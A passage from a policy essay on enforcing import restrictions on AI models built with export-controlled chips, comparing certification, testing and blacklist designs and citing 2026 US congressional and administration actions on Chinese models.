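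Whether M was listed would depend on whether an agency had learned of a rental contract, intercepted a message or found an engineer willing to talk. A small importing state may have no such agency and would have to rely on an ally, where M's main competitors might be based. If the state listed M by mistake, the developer would have to prove that no Blackwell chip had ever been used to develop it. This is the completeness claim, which is the hardest to prove.

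The state could make this fairer by setting out how a developer can get off the list. M's developer might offer billing records from its cloud provider, a chip inventory that inspectors can sample, and interviews with the staff who ran the training. Officials could weigh this evidence against the original tip, though it would not prove that there were no other chips. This would also burden developers less than universal certification, because only those already under suspicion would have to open their records. A developer with a poor case would probably decline, but one with a good case would also have to decline if its government forbade it to cooperate.

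### Downloads and foreign servers

All three designs assume that a model arrives at a border. Most models arrive as a download, which no customs officer sees, or stay on a server abroad while customers send questions and receive answers.

| Design | M as a free download | M on a foreign server |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The state can require platforms and businesses to refuse files without one | The certificate describes a file that the state never receives |
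| Test on suspicion | Officials can fetch the file and test it, but can't recall the copies | Officials have nothing to test |
| List | The state can ban a name or a fingerprint, and both are easy to change | The state can order companies not to buy the service |

Changing a single weight gives a file a new fingerprint, so anyone can get a banned model past the first design's list of forbidden files with almost no effort. Under the third design, a certified model changed this way loses its certificate. That makes the certificate scheme harder to evade, but every fine-tuned or rounded version would need a new certificate, including the many that honest users make for themselves. Tests of descent could help officials recognise an altered copy of a listed model, at least when nobody has tried hard to disguise it.

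Even recognising the copies is difficult once they are inside other products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They wrote that a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and built into other products that don't disclose its origin, and that replacing it can take months. The committees used document requests, written answers and briefings to find out which models three companies were using. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the software company Anysphere had built its main in-house model on one from Moonshot, and that Airbnb was using Alibaba's models for customer support.

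In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) pointed out that downloadable weights could make such a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Copies would keep circulating among individuals and on foreign websites despite the ban. It would have more effect on companies with lawyers and auditors, which also provide most of the revenue. Losing those customers would hurt M's developer, which wants to sell its model, far more than a developer that gives its weights away.

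If M runs on a foreign server, the state can order banks, app stores and businesses not to deal with its developer, which is much easier than chasing copies of a file. But the state has no weights to examine, so it can't look for a trace or compare fingerprints. It could require the developer to bring the weights to a sealed facility for testing before selling access, but it would then have to trust that the server was running the same model, and the developer could quietly replace it the next day. Other companies could also buy M's answers abroad and resell them under a different name.

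The chip evidence is best for open models, which anyone can download and test, but that availability also makes them the hardest to stop. There is almost no such evidence for closed models, which a state can block far more easily. The US diffusion rule covered only closed models, so to enforce it by checking the weights for traces of the chips, BIS would first have had to get the weights from the companies it suspected.

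This may explain why the restrictions that governments have adopted or proposed depend on who developed the model. The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek's technology from their systems. The House committees want Congress and the administration to extend the restrictions to other Chinese developers, to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for Chinese models. Officials can apply these rules without knowing anything about the chips used in training. A similar rule in the importing state would bar M from government systems because of where its developer is based, even if its declaration were entirely true.
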